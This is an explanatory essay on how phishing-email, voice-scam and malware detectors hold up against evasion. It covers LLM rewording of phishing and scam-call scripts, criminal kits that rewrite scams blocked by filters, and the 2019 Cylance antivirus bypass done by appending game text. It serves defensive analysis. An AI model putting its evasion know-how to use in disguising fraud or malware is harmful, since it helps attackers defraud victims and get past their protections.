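In the second comparison, conversational wording was about equally common in the messages PhishingV3 missed and those it caught. Across the five LLMs, the difference ranged from 0.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher in the missed messages, and it was not statistically significant for any of them.

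Missed messages contained less urgency, which is a tone cue, but also fewer of the words that usually express the request, such as references to logging in or submitting details. "Tone" is therefore too broad an explanation. Among the freely rewritten messages, the gap for these action cues was more than twice the gap for urgency. In the other comparison, urgency had the largest gap, so the evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking of the cues.

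The cues also tend to occur together. An old-fashioned phishing email may urgently demand that the reader log in and submit details, and a rewrite can remove all these signs at once. The percentages do not show which loss mattered most to the detector, so Chen and colleagues are right to describe their findings as associations rather than causes. To separate the effects, researchers could remove only the urgency from one copy of each message and only the login wording from another, then compare the verdicts.

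Chen and colleagues identified cues by using ChatGPT to group recurring trigger words and phrases into categories, which they then reviewed by hand. This method can miss a login request that is worded unusually or appears only on the page the message links to. A rewritten message with such a request could be as harmful as the original. But the rewrite could also have made the request so vague that fewer people would act on it. The experiment measured only how detectors responded, so its results don't show which of these happened.

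A reworded email can also pressure its reader without the usual urgent words. Among the freely rewritten messages, those that SecureNet missed contained fewer explicit urgency cues than those it caught, but scored higher on some measures of scarcity, the suggestion that time or supply is limited. The effect size was about 0.42, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen missed message would score higher than a randomly chosen caught one about 71% of the time. SecureNet seems to respond more to particular expressions of urgency than to the pressure itself.

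### Why persuasion stops being a useful signal

The scarcity scores come from a broader attempt to detect phishing by how it persuades people. Chen and colleagues used an existing model to score messages for six principles of persuasion: authority, liking, reciprocity, social proof, scarcity and commitment. They looked at 21 pairs, including each principle paired with itself.

In human-written messages, phishing scored higher than harmless mail on all the reported pairs. The effect sizes ranged from 0.107 to 0.304, so a random phishing message would outscore a random harmless one about 55% to 65% of the time. Each pair is weak evidence alone, but a detector can combine many weak signals. In LLM-written messages, phishing still scored significantly higher on only two pairs, with effect sizes of 0.039 and 0.032, barely better than a coin toss. It scored slightly lower on twelve pairs, and seven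 showed no significant difference.

It would be natural to assume that LLMs make phishing less persuasive, but they raised its persuasion scores. The problem is that they raised the scores of harmless mail even more. Chen and colleagues calculated the difference between the two increases:

δ(phishing) = median score of LLM-written phishing − median score of human-written phishing

δ(harmless) = median score of LLM-written harmless mail − median score of human-written harmless mail

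κ = δ(phishing) − δ(harmless)

A positive κ means that machine writing raised the score more in phishing than in harmless mail. For liking paired with itself, the median rose by 0.699 in phishing and 0.807 in harmless mail, so κ was −0.108. For authority with reciprocity, the increases were 0.173 and 0.265, so κ was −0.092. A plausible reason is that LLMs write courteous, helpful prose whatever the purpose of the message, so a meeting reminder contains much of the same friendliness as a fraudulent account notice.

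As more people draft ordinary email with LLMs, persuasive language will become a weaker sign of phishing, just as genuine urgent mail made "urgent" a weaker sign in the four-word filter. A detector trained on older mail will therefore give persuasive language too much weight.

The effect of a feature can also depend on the detector. Messages that scored higher for liking, or friendliness, were somewhat more likely to get past SecureNet (effect of 0.123), but XGBoost and Rspamd were more likely to catch them (effects of 0.169 and 0.323).

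### The choice of language model

Detection also depends on which LLM an attacker chooses to write the emails. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts and procedure with six models, and the detection rate of every detector they tested varied significantly with the model. The table gives the MCC of four of the detectors.

| Detector | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
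| SecureNet | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| T5-Phishing | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| XGBoost | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

SecureNet did well on emails reworded by Llama and Ministral, both openly available models, while T5-Phishing did worse than chance on them. T5-Phishing did better than SecureNet on emails reworded by GPT-5.4. Averaging a detector's results over several models would hide these failures.

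SecureNet caught 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing messages. XGBoost, the writing-style classifier described earlier, caught 87.8%, but both have an MCC of 0.20. If half the test messages were phishing, these figures would mean that SecureNet flagged almost no legitimate messages and XGBoost flagged about 72% of them. XGBoost's high detection rate would then be largely due to flagging most messages of both kinds. The classifier's original study reported 96% accuracy.

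The models differ in how they tell the reader to act. Direct instructions to visit a link or page appeared in 37.1% of GPT-5.4's phishing messages and 83.6% of Gemini's. Across the six models, the share of messages with a request to click or open something ranged from 23.0% to 59.5%. A detector that relies on such phrases will do better on some models' messages than on others'. The detectors' training data may also have contained more text from some models, but the experiment did not test this.

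These results apply to detectors that mainly analyse text. Commercial email filters can also use the sender's identity, the message's route and reports from other customers. Chen and colleagues note that their benchmark lacks such signals. They also warn that some labels may be wrong and that undisclosed training data could have included some test messages. They do not claim that LLM-written phishing is always harder to detect.

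### What criminals are doing

Estimates of how much real phishing comes from LLMs vary widely. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails showed signs of AI use. AegisAI's *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* (2026), a press release from an email security company, reports that AI-generated spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) made up 13.9% of all the phishing the company observed in 2025, up from 2.8%. The figures measure different things, and companies that sell defences have an interest in reporting high numbers.

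Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found no two identical phishing messages across hundreds of incidents, which Huntress took as a sign of generative AI. This evidence is indirect, since attackers can also vary their messages in simpler ways, such as filling in templates.

The security company Varonis claimed that one criminal kit tests emails against spam filters and automatically rewrites those the filters block (Udinmwen, November 2026, *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*). Varonis was less impressed by the AI assistant in another kit, whose drafts still needed editing, according to Techzine's *Bluekit combines AI and phishing in a new all-in-one platform*.

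If such automatic rewriting works as claimed, it gives criminals the same advantage that Lowd and Meek's attacker gained from sending test messages. But evidence outside the text may survive the rewriting. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that the security company Cofense saw 76% of the first links in attacks only once during 2025, but that 94% of those links used infrastructure it had already seen.

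### Checking who sent the message

One such piece of evidence is the sender's address. A fraudulent email from "PayPal" can use any tone, but it normally comes from an address that PayPal doesn't own. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, built a detector around this contradiction. It works in several steps:

1. A language model marks the words that name the supposed sender and the words that ask the reader to act, for example by clicking, replying or downloading something.
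2. A second model matches the name to an entry in a database, allowing for misspellings. The initial database linked 3,650 organisations to 4,536 official email domains (the part of an address after the @).
3. PiMRef compares the official domains with the domain of the sender's address. If the email claims to come from a colleague, it compares the sender's domain with the recipient's.
4. It flags the email if the domains do not match and the email asks for some action.

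PiMRef flags an email when the sender's actual domain is not one of the official domains for the claimed identity and the text contains at least one request. Rewording should not change the verdict if the claimed identity and the request stay recognisable and the sender's address stays the same, as it did in Afane and colleagues' rewrites.

Without the requirement that an email contain a request, PiMRef's false positive rate rose from 1.19% to 13.79%, and recall rose by only about one point. Without the check on supposed colleagues, recall fell from 91.18% to 64.90%.

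In Liu and colleagues' own tests, PiMRef caught 91.2% of the Nazario phishing emails from 2015 to 2023 and wrongly flagged 25 of 2,103 legitimate emails (1.19%). The abstract gives 0.81%, which is SpamAssassin's rate in the same test. PiMRef also caught 86.4% of 14,672 phishing emails that an LLM had tailored to real researchers. SpamAssassin caught only 2.5% of the Nazario emails in this study, compared with 96% in Afane and colleagues' sample from the same collection. Settings, email headers and the choice of emails can evidently change a detector's results more than rewording does.

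Liu and colleagues also tested reordering by having an LLM rearrange the parts of 500 of the tailored emails and move their links, while keeping the claimed sender and the purpose. PiMRef caught 81.0% of these. HelpHed, an older detector, had caught 96.3% of the full set in its stronger version but only 1.6% of the rearranged emails. They found that HelpHed depended heavily on how an email's text was encoded for transmission. Another detector, D-Fence, relied on the number of mail servers recorded in the headers. It flagged 97% of the legitimate emails and none of the 14,672 tailored ones. Liu and colleagues had trained both detectors on Nazario phishing and Enron mail, a combination that makes such shortcuts easy to learn.

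### Why PiMRef scored so low in the larger benchmark

In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, PiMRef had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of only 0.0831 on human-written messages and 0.0759 on LLM-written ones. The results of PiMRef's own tests on the newer Nazario emails and the 2,103 legitimate ones work out to an MCC of about 0.90. A difference this large suggests that the two studies gave PiMRef different information or very different kinds of messages.

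PiMRef's low score may well be due to missing sender addresses, without which it has nothing to compare with the official domain. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they supplied the addresses. Their overview of defences appears to list PiMRef as needing only the message text, although their discussion describes it as using sender identities. The benchmark's messages may also have included invented organisations or no clear sender, both of which PiMRef handles poorly. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against identity checks. Running PiMRef again on messages with complete, genuine headers would help show whether missing sender information caused the low score.

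PiMRef is also likely to do worse in everyday use than in Liu and colleagues' tests. They discarded 5,758 generated emails because the organisations in them did not exist. They counted only 2,529 of Pajola and colleagues' 8,308 generated phishing emails, the ones that imitated real organisations. When they labelled a university's spam by hand, they counted an email as phishing only if it impersonated someone and asked for an action, which are the two things PiMRef checks. Its recall of 80.5% on that spam therefore excludes other kinds of phishing.

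Three volunteers also ran PiMRef on their own mail, where 90.29% of its alerts (93 of 103) were correct. However, 87 of the 93 correct alerts were for simulated phishing emails that the researchers had sent. Without those emails, 6 of 16 alerts would have been correct.

False alarms mostly come from organisations that send mail through someone else's domain. Liu and colleagues found genuine newsletters from the US tax authority sent through an outside mailing service, and *Wall Street Journal* mail sent from its parent company's domain. In a larger set of 90,155 legitimate emails, PiMRef flagged 250. Approving the ten most frequent senders would have removed 216 of those alerts. However, each exception needs maintenance and could help an attacker who gains control of the approved address.

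PiMRef checks identity, but it still has to recognise a request from its wording. Its language model learned to do this from Nazario and Enron emails, with paraphrases added during training. In a test with LLM paraphrases, its recognition of requests fell only from 90% to 88%. But it missed a real phishing email that invited the reader to act with the phrase "Surprise in your inbox", because the phrase contained no clear instruction. Chen and colleagues found fewer explicit action cues in the messages that detectors missed, so this weakness could matter more as attackers reword emails more freely.

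The approach is also of little use when the sender's address is genuine. An attacker who takes over a supplier's account can send a payment request from the supplier's real domain, and PiMRef will find no contradiction. Liu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their scope and recommend checking them against the sender's past behaviour and the company's payment procedures. AegisAI claims that 72.6% of successful AI-generated attacks in its data passed email authentication, the standard check that a message really comes from the domain it gives, and attributes this to compromised accounts. The percentage alone doesn't establish that, because attackers can also authenticate mail from domains they have registered themselves. PiMRef could still catch mail from an attacker's own domain if the domain didn't match the claimed organisation, but for a hijacked account the company would need to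 confirm the request another way, such as by calling a number it already has on file.

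## Scam phone calls rewritten as ordinary conversation

Phone scammers work from scripts, and a language model can reword a script as easily as an email. In voice phishing, the caller poses as a prosecutor, a bank employee or another trusted person to get money or personal details. Detectors usually convert the call to text and classify the transcript, so they depend on wording much as email filters do. Much of the research uses Korean calls because the South Korean government has released hundreds of recordings and transcripts of real scams.

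In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) trained ten classifiers on scam phone calls, then had language models rewrite the scams as friendly conversation. The classifiers' average accuracy fell from 97.66% to 81.35% on the versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the two percentages measure different things, and the study did not show that the rewritten calls would still deceive anyone.

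### What small talk teaches a classifier

The data came from KorCCVi, a collection of 609 real scam calls and 609 everyday conversations. *Exploiting Korean Language Model to Improve Korean Voice Phishing Detection* (Moussavou Boussougou and Park, 2022) describes the collection and includes samples from it, such as a scam call in which someone claiming to be from the prosecution asks about a bank account in the listener's name, and a harmless conversation about missing a flight.

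Words such as "prosecution" and "account" separate these scam and harmless calls very well, but a real investigator or a bank's fraud team would use them too. If the harmless class contains few such calls, a classifier can score well by recognising the subject of the conversation, without learning what makes a call fraudulent, such as an instruction to move savings into a stranger's account. In Moussavou Boussougou and Park's test, the Korean language model KoBERT was 99.60% accurate even though it processed at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A passage that short can reveal the subject of a call without containing the fraudulent request.

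In *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision*, Sim and Kim (2025) wrote 58 transcripts of harmless calls that resemble scams, including police summonses, descriptions of loan products and friends discussing a scam attempt. KoBERT was 98.52% accurate on 54 scams and 216 ordinary calls, but its accuracy fell to 56.25% when these transcripts replaced the ordinary calls.

The paper gives only accuracy, but the counts narrow down where the errors were. KoBERT made four mistakes in the first test, so it caught at least 50 of the 54 scams. If the second test used the same scams, which seems likely from the counts, KoBERT flagged between 45 and 49 of the 58 lookalikes, roughly 80%.

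Errors on such calls matter because many scammers imitate institutions. A South Korean lawmaker quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Crime Takes No Holidays... 40,000 Voice-Phishing Cases Over Six Holiday Seasons* said more than 70% of cases involved such impersonation. A detector therefore most needs honest calls from those institutions for comparison, and KorCCVi's everyday conversations do not provide them.

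### How word counts respond to rewriting

Like several of the email detectors, Li and colleagues' classifiers used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours words that are frequent in one transcript but rare in the collection:

TF-IDF = (occurrences of the word ÷ words in the transcript) × ln(*N* ÷ *DF*)

*N* is the number of transcripts in the collection and *DF* is the number that contain the word.

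Suppose, with invented counts, that "account" occurs six times in a 200-word scam and appears in 400 of the 1,218 transcripts. Its TF-IDF is 6/200 × ln(1,218/400) = 0.033. A rewrite replaces three of the mentions with other expressions and adds 100 words of friendly conversation. The value is now 3/300 × ln(1,218/400) = 0.011, a third of what it was, although the caller may be asking about the same account. (Software packages scale these numbers in different ways, but padding generally still weakens the original words.)

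A detector may not use the replacement words at all. Moussavou Boussougou and Park limited their TF-IDF vocabulary to 2,000 words, so their model had no feature for a synonym outside that list.

Friendly filler dilutes the suspicious words in a scam call. It also adds words that the classifier associates with harmless calls, because its harmless training examples are friendly conversations. If those examples included genuine bank and police calls, the classifier would give such filler less weight. Li and colleagues told the language model to reword the calls and add filler in a single instruction, so their results do not show which change hurt detection more.

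The ten classifiers responded very differently. The table shows six of them, with the results for GPT-4o's rewrites of all 609 scams.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original test calls | Share of rewritten scams caught | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.8% | 95.9% | 2.9 |
| LightGBM | 98.4% | 86.2% | 12.2 |
| AdaBoost | 98.4% | 83.4% | 14.9 |
| Linear SVM | 99.6% | 78.0% | 21.6 |
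| Logistic regression | 99.2% | 76.4% | 22.8 |
| Gradient boosting | 95.5% | 64.5% | 31.0 |

Random forest lost 2.88 points and gradient boosting lost 30.96. Both combine many decision trees, which classify a transcript through a series of tests on its features. A random forest builds its trees separately from random samples of the data and words, so its predictions tend to depend on many words. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors and may rely more on a few strongly predictive words. This could explain part of the gap, but LightGBM, which also uses gradient boosting, lost far less.

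The linear SVM was the most accurate classifier on the original calls, but it lost more than 21 points on the rewritten ones and was not the most robust. Lowd and Meek found the same pattern in spam filters.

### What the two accuracy figures measure

Accuracy on the original calls was measured on 244 test calls, a mixture of scams and everyday conversations, while accuracy on the rewritten calls was measured on scams alone. The second figure is therefore recall. Gradient boosting's 64.53%, for example, means it detected 393 of 609 scams.

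This makes the exact loss uncertain. Gradient boosting misclassified 11 of the 244 original test calls. If half of those calls were scams, its original recall was between 91% (if all 11 errors were missed scams) and 100% (if none were), so rewriting reduced its recall by 26 to 35 percentage points.

The 609 rewritten scams also include versions of calls used to train the classifiers. Li and colleagues trained them on 64% of the collection, which would include about 390 of the scams. A classifier probably recognises a rewritten call more easily if it was trained on the original, so the loss on new scams could be larger than the published loss. A better test would rewrite only scams held back from training and compare recall before and after.

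Li and colleagues report that the fall was statistically significant, with *p* = 0.00098. This value is 1/1,024, the probability that ten fair coins all land heads, because all ten classifiers scored lower. It does not measure the size of the fall. The ten results are also not independent, since every classifier learned from the same calls.

A lower threshold for flagging calls might recover some of the lost detection. The study reports that AdaBoost caught only 83.4% of the scams after rewriting, but its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scam gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless call, was still 0.96. Most rewritten scams must therefore still have scored above most harmless calls. However, if those harmless calls were small talk, the threshold could be lowered a long way without many false alarms. If the test had included genuine calls from banks and police, a much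 smaller reduction would probably have caused many false alarms.

### Whether a rewritten scam is still a scam

Li and colleagues also compared rewrites by four language models on a smaller set of scams. They say the set has 100 transcripts, but their published percentages correspond to 146. Rewrites by GPT-4o mini reduced average accuracy by 3.42 percentage points, those by Gemini 2.0 by 7.18, GPT-4o by 16.16 and Qwen2.5 by 33.83.

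To check that the rewrites kept the meaning of the originals, the study used BERTScore. A language model called BERT converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its context. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, using cosine similarity, and averages the results. For an original with *m* tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₘ and a rewrite with *n* tokens *c*₁ to *c*ₙ:

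BERTScore recall = (1/*m*) × the sum, over every *r*ᵢ, of the highest similarity between *r*ᵢ and any *c*ⱼ

BERTScore precision = (1/*n*) × the sum, over every *c*ⱼ, of the highest similarity between *c*ⱼ and any *r*ᵢ

F1 combines the two as before. GPT-4o's rewrites scored between 0.72 and 0.75, and Li and colleagues concluded that they preserved the malicious intent.

BERTScore can't support that conclusion, because it measures how similar the wording is in context and doesn't check who is asking whom to do what. An honest bank employee who describes a scam to a customer would use much of the same language as the scammer. The study also gives no reference point, such as the score for two unrelated scams or for a scam and a genuine bank call, so it's hard to tell whether 0.75 is high.

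BERTScore recall is an average over tokens, so it can also stay high when a rewrite drops the one sentence the scam depends on. Suppose the demand for payment takes up 20 tokens of a 400-token script, and a rewrite removes it. If the similarity for those 20 tokens falls from 0.75 to 0.40 and the rest stays at 0.75, recall falls only from 0.75 to 0.73.

Qwen2.5's rewrites caused the largest fall in accuracy, but they are the least convincing evidence of successful evasion. Their scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.85, with a peak around 0.65, and Li and colleagues found that the model often produced incoherent or off-topic text. A detector that passes an incoherent conversation about something else has not missed a scam, even though the test counts it as an error.

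The paper also prints one of GPT-4o's rewrites, which keeps the names of banks and mentions accounts but reads like acquaintances sharing concerns about banking. Nobody claims to be an official or asks the listener for money or account details. The original is fragmentary too, so the comparison is imperfect, but the example does not support the claim that the deception survived the rewrite.

A rewritten scam call that gets past a detector counts as an evasion only if it is still harmful. Researchers could check this in two stages. First, reviewers who don't know whether the detector flagged the call would read each rewrite and record whether the false identity, the pretext and the harmful request are all still there. Then, with approval from an ethics board, volunteers would hear either an original or a rewritten call in a simulation, and the researchers would compare how suspicious each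 group became and how many in each would have complied.

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulation to test warnings. Its 98 participants heard a scripted call from a supposed prosecutor and rated their suspicion at five stages. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 6.27 with continuing AI warnings, 6.00 with a single warning and 5.23 with none. The participants knew that the call might be a scam, which probably raised all three figures. A study of rewritten calls would have the same problem, but it could still compare the originals with the rewrites.

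A better measure would be the share of all rewrites that both pass the detector and remain deceptive. Gradient boosting missed 216 of GPT-4o's 609 rewrites, or 35%. If only half of those 216 would still work as scams, the share would be 18%. The email rewording results have the same limitation.

### Training on honest calls that resemble scams

For *Towards Reliable and Practical Phishing Detection*, Cho and Seo (2025) collected Korean scam calls and text messages reported to the authorities, then chose harmless examples with similar themes and vocabulary, such as legitimate loan offers. The voice part of their dataset contains 2,973 scam calls and 7,513 harmless ones.

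They trained two versions of a small language model, each with a different set of harmless examples, and tested both on the same difficult calls. The version trained with general conversation had a published accuracy of 0.42, presumably 42%, while the version trained with the new harmless examples reached 85.21%. The first figure needs checking because it is worse than guessing on an evenly divided test. But the same change also raised accuracy on text messages, from 56.79% to 71.56%.

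Genuine police calls were unavailable, so for scams that imitate government agencies, Cho and Seo used customer service calls, casual conversations and calls from news and polling organisations as the harmless comparison. This may have limited what the detector could learn. When they trained KoBERT on bank-impersonation scams, it was 88.42% accurate on government impersonation, which it had not seen. When they trained it on government impersonation, it was only 54.72% accurate on bank impersonation, close to guessing.

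The quality of the transcript also affected detection. The same small model was 70.59% accurate with the weakest speech-recognition system and 94.73% accurate with the best. A detector tested on clean transcripts may do much worse on a noisy phone line.

Enlarging the old collection is a less promising fix. *Korean Voice Phishing Detection Dataset with Multilingual Back-Translation and SMOTE Augmentations* (Moussavou Boussougou, Hamandawana and Park) expands a version of KorCCVi partly by translating transcripts into other languages and back. The resulting paraphrases may help with rewording, but translation cannot add genuine police calls that the collection never contained.

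Sim and Kim instead gave Llama 3, a relatively small open model, 11 criteria describing the steps of known scams, such as instructions to hand cash to a courier or to withdraw savings for an "investigation". They also trained it to reproduce GPT-4o's scores. On the test with 58 lookalikes, Llama 3 reached 94.64% accuracy, compared with 56.25% for KoBERT and 99.11% for the best GPT-4o setting. These are the best results from several ways of dividing up the transcripts, and the test had only 112 calls, so one call changes accuracy by almost one percentage point.

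These criteria concern the caller's actions, so they should be harder to evade by paraphrase. But a caller can still lower the overall score by adding harmless chat, because the system divides a transcript into blocks, scores each from 0 to 10 and averages the scores, weighted by block length. A scam that scores 8 throughout falls to 4 if the caller adds an equal amount of chat that scores 0. Using the highest block score instead of the average would avoid this.

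### Judging a call while it is still going on

A scam detector on a phone has to warn users before they send money. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) reports that one language model missed only 4.5% of scams when it classified whole conversations, but a warning based on the whole call may come too late. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes this trade-off between accuracy and speed as a central problem in earlier work on phone scams.

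Individual sentences are also poor evidence of a scam, since a scammer's reassuring remarks resemble anyone else's. Cho and Seo therefore had their detector reanalyze the call from the beginning each time another 16 tokens arrived. This improved accuracy, especially when the new segments were short.

They also report that the system caught 86.95% of scams in the first fifth of the call, but this is not good evidence of early detection. The figure comes from a setting that caught every scam with a precision of only 0.5. The difficult test set contains equal numbers of scam and harmless calls, so a detector that flagged every call would have the same recall and precision.

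Kim and colleagues trained models on unfinished conversations from 571 real scams, using genuine police summonses as the harmless examples. The models had to judge whether the call was a scam, predict the caller's next line and explain its purpose. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, which has 10.8 billion parameters (adjustable values), from 71% to 98%. GPT-4o reached 90% without this training, but it flagged about a fifth of the harmless examples, compared with about 2% for the trained model. Scams are much harder to tell apart from real summonses than from small talk, but all the harmless examples follow one scenario, so the model could still fail on calls from a bank.

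Phones need smaller models, and two also did well. One with about 1 billion parameters reached 91%, and another with 2.4 billion reached 94%. Kim and colleagues have designed a phone app around the method but have not tested its speed. According to Asia Business Daily, Samsung and South Korea's three mobile carriers already offer services that analyse calls in real time. Keeping the analysis on the phone doesn't settle every privacy concern. It can "still feel like being wiretapped", according to the full title of *I know my data doesn’t leave my phone*, in which Park, Yoon and colleagues tested a prototype with 30 people.

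Privacy also limits the supply of training calls, so some researchers generate them. *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 28,511 Chinese recordings with matching text. For some, software read transcripts of real calls aloud in new voices. For others, language models imitated real calls or played the caller and the recipient. The harmless calls cover seven kinds of everyday business, including customer enquiries, appointments and food delivery, which is closer to a useful comparison than small talk.

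Training on this collection raised one audio model's F1 for fraud detection from 58.51% to 84.78%. The paper averages F1 over both classes, so a system that labeled everything fraud would score about 36%. But Ma and colleagues deliberately strengthened urgency, authority and false warmth in the synthetic scam voices. A model could learn these exaggerated tones as a shortcut and still score well on a test with the same kind of voices.

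Real recordings would show whether that happened. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), which builds on the collection to forecast how a scam call will develop, leaves validation on real calls to future work because the law limits access to them. Better data may not be enough. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (Kang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on four voice-phishing tasks and found that models of all sizes had low accuracy in recognising the topic and structure of a conversation.

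## The antivirus product that trusted text from a video game

An attacker can add any amount of harmless-looking text to a program file without weakening the attack, because the program never has to use that text. A scam call padded with small talk, by contrast, still has to persuade the listener. In July 2019, two researchers in Sydney showed that adding such text was enough to get most malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network.

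Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the product scored a file. The engine measured properties such as the file's date stamp, its structure and the text inside it, and converted them into 7,000 features. Three rounds of matrix multiplication reduced these to a score between −1,000 (most malicious) and +1,000 (most harmless). In the four-word filter, a high score means the opposite. A second mechanism could override the score if the file closely resembled one of a few dozen listed programs. The researchers thought Cylance had added it to correct the main model's mistakes.

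One of the listed programs was a popular online game. When the researchers added inert text from the game to Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, its score rose from −852 to +999, although its code had not changed. The main model probably caused this by giving the game's text more weight than everything suspicious in the file. The override list is a less likely cause, because a file had to resemble the game in thousands of features to qualify.

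The researchers then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the average score rose from −920 to +630, and about 84% of the files passed. With more of the same content, 340 of the 384 (88.5%) passed. The researchers also ran some of the modified files on machines protected by CylancePROTECT, which did not stop them. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, says in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up took about a week.

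### What the company disputed and changed

BlackBerry had bought Cylance earlier that year. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first confirmed the problem, but three days after publication it disputed that the bypass was "universal". It said the technique defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The objection to "universal" is fair, because the product still caught more than a tenth of the files.

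CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official warning about the flaw, reports a 50% success rate for the bypass in Cylance's internal tests, compared with about 85% in the researchers' tests. Different malware samples could explain the gap. According to the warning, an attacker would need little effort to evade detection at either rate.

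BlackBerry Cylance added tampering checks to the software that reads each file, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the particular text the researchers had used, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features.

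In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and said it could not check the business edition. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that a testing company, SE Labs, modified common malware with the original technique and others, and that the updated product detected every variation. BlackBerry Cylance requested the test, and its summary gives neither the number of files nor the false positive rate. The false positive rate matters because Ashkenazy believed that the bias existed to stop false alarms on games. If so, removing the bias could bring them back.

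### How correcting a false alarm can create a blind spot

Cylance has not published its training data, so the origin of the bias can only be inferred. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had put the game on the override list and later retrained the main model to classify it correctly. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the model learns the attributes of good files and "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

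Here is an example, with invented scores, of how this could happen. Suppose an engine adds up weights as the four-word filter does, with positive weights for signs of harm, and flags any file that scores above 0.9, which requires a total weight above about 2.2. The engine flags the game because the game's anti-cheating software inspects other programs, as some malware does. The company then adds the game to the harmless training examples, and training gives the game's text a weight of −7.

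| File | Suspicious features | Game's text | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, before the correction | +4 | 0 | +4 | 0.98 |
| Game, after the correction | +4 | −7 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Malware | +6 | none | +6 | 0.998 |
| Malware with the game's text | +6 | −7 | −1 | 0.27 |

Reducing the weight of the suspicious features would also have stopped the engine from flagging the game, but the engine would then have missed malware that shares those features. The game's text appears in hardly any other file, so giving it a negative weight fixes the false alarm without adding errors on the training data.

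A weight of −2 on the game's text would have been enough for the game to pass with a score of 0.88, while malware containing that text would still have scored 0.98. But training usually rewards more confident answers even after the verdict is right, and there were no malicious training examples containing the text to keep the weight from falling further. A few harmless examples created a shortcut here, whereas adding genuine urgent mail to a phishing filter's training data weakens one.

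### What MalConv learned from file headers

Engineers chose the properties that CylancePROTECT measured, whereas MalConv, a neural network introduced in 2017, learns its own features from a program's raw bytes. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) examined which bytes determined MalConv's verdicts.

They used integrated gradients, a method that compares a file with a neutral baseline, in this case an empty file. It moves from the baseline to the real file in small steps and records how strongly the score responds to each input along the way:

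contribution of input *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × the average slope of *f* with respect to *xᵢ* between *x′* and *x*

Here *x* is the real file, *x′* is the baseline and *f* is the network's score. The contributions add up to the difference between the two files' scores, so the researchers could total them for each part of a program.

In the malware that Demetrio and colleagues analysed, the main file headers, which tell Windows how to load the program, contributed more to MalConv's verdicts than the code did. MalConv even gave weight to the DOS header, which is left over from an older operating system and contains only two values that modern Windows needs. When the researchers changed only the unused bytes of that header, MalConv classified 52 of 60 malicious files as harmless.

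The stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections, is an overstatement, because the results show that the code also had a large effect. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that the headers of harmful and harmless files happened to differ in the training data, but they did not test this by retraining the network on other files.

### A score that added content cannot lower

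A monotone classifier rules out the Cylance bypass by design. Let *x* and *x′* now be the feature values of a file before and after a change, and let *x* ≤ *x′* mean that no feature has gone down. A classifier *f*, with high scores meaning harmful, is monotone if

*x* ≤ *x′* ⇒ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*)

If a classifier adds up weighted features and none of the weights is negative, an attacker who can only increase feature values can never lower the score. Features typical of harmless files then get a weight of zero. They help set the threshold during training, but they cannot lower a file's score afterwards.

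In the invented example, the game's text would have no weight, so the malware would keep its total of +6 whatever the attacker added. But the game would return to +4, and the engine would flag it again. More generally, a harmless program that has every feature of some malware, plus others of its own, must score at least as high as the malware, so the operator has to either accept a false alarm on the harmless program or miss the malware.

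Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured this drawback by training four detectors with and without negative weights. The two malware detectors, MalConv and one that looked for particular six-byte sequences, learned from 2 million files. The two spam filters learned from the TREC collections of 2006 and 2007. The table gives results on unaltered test items.

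| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Recall, ordinary | Recall, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 94.0% |

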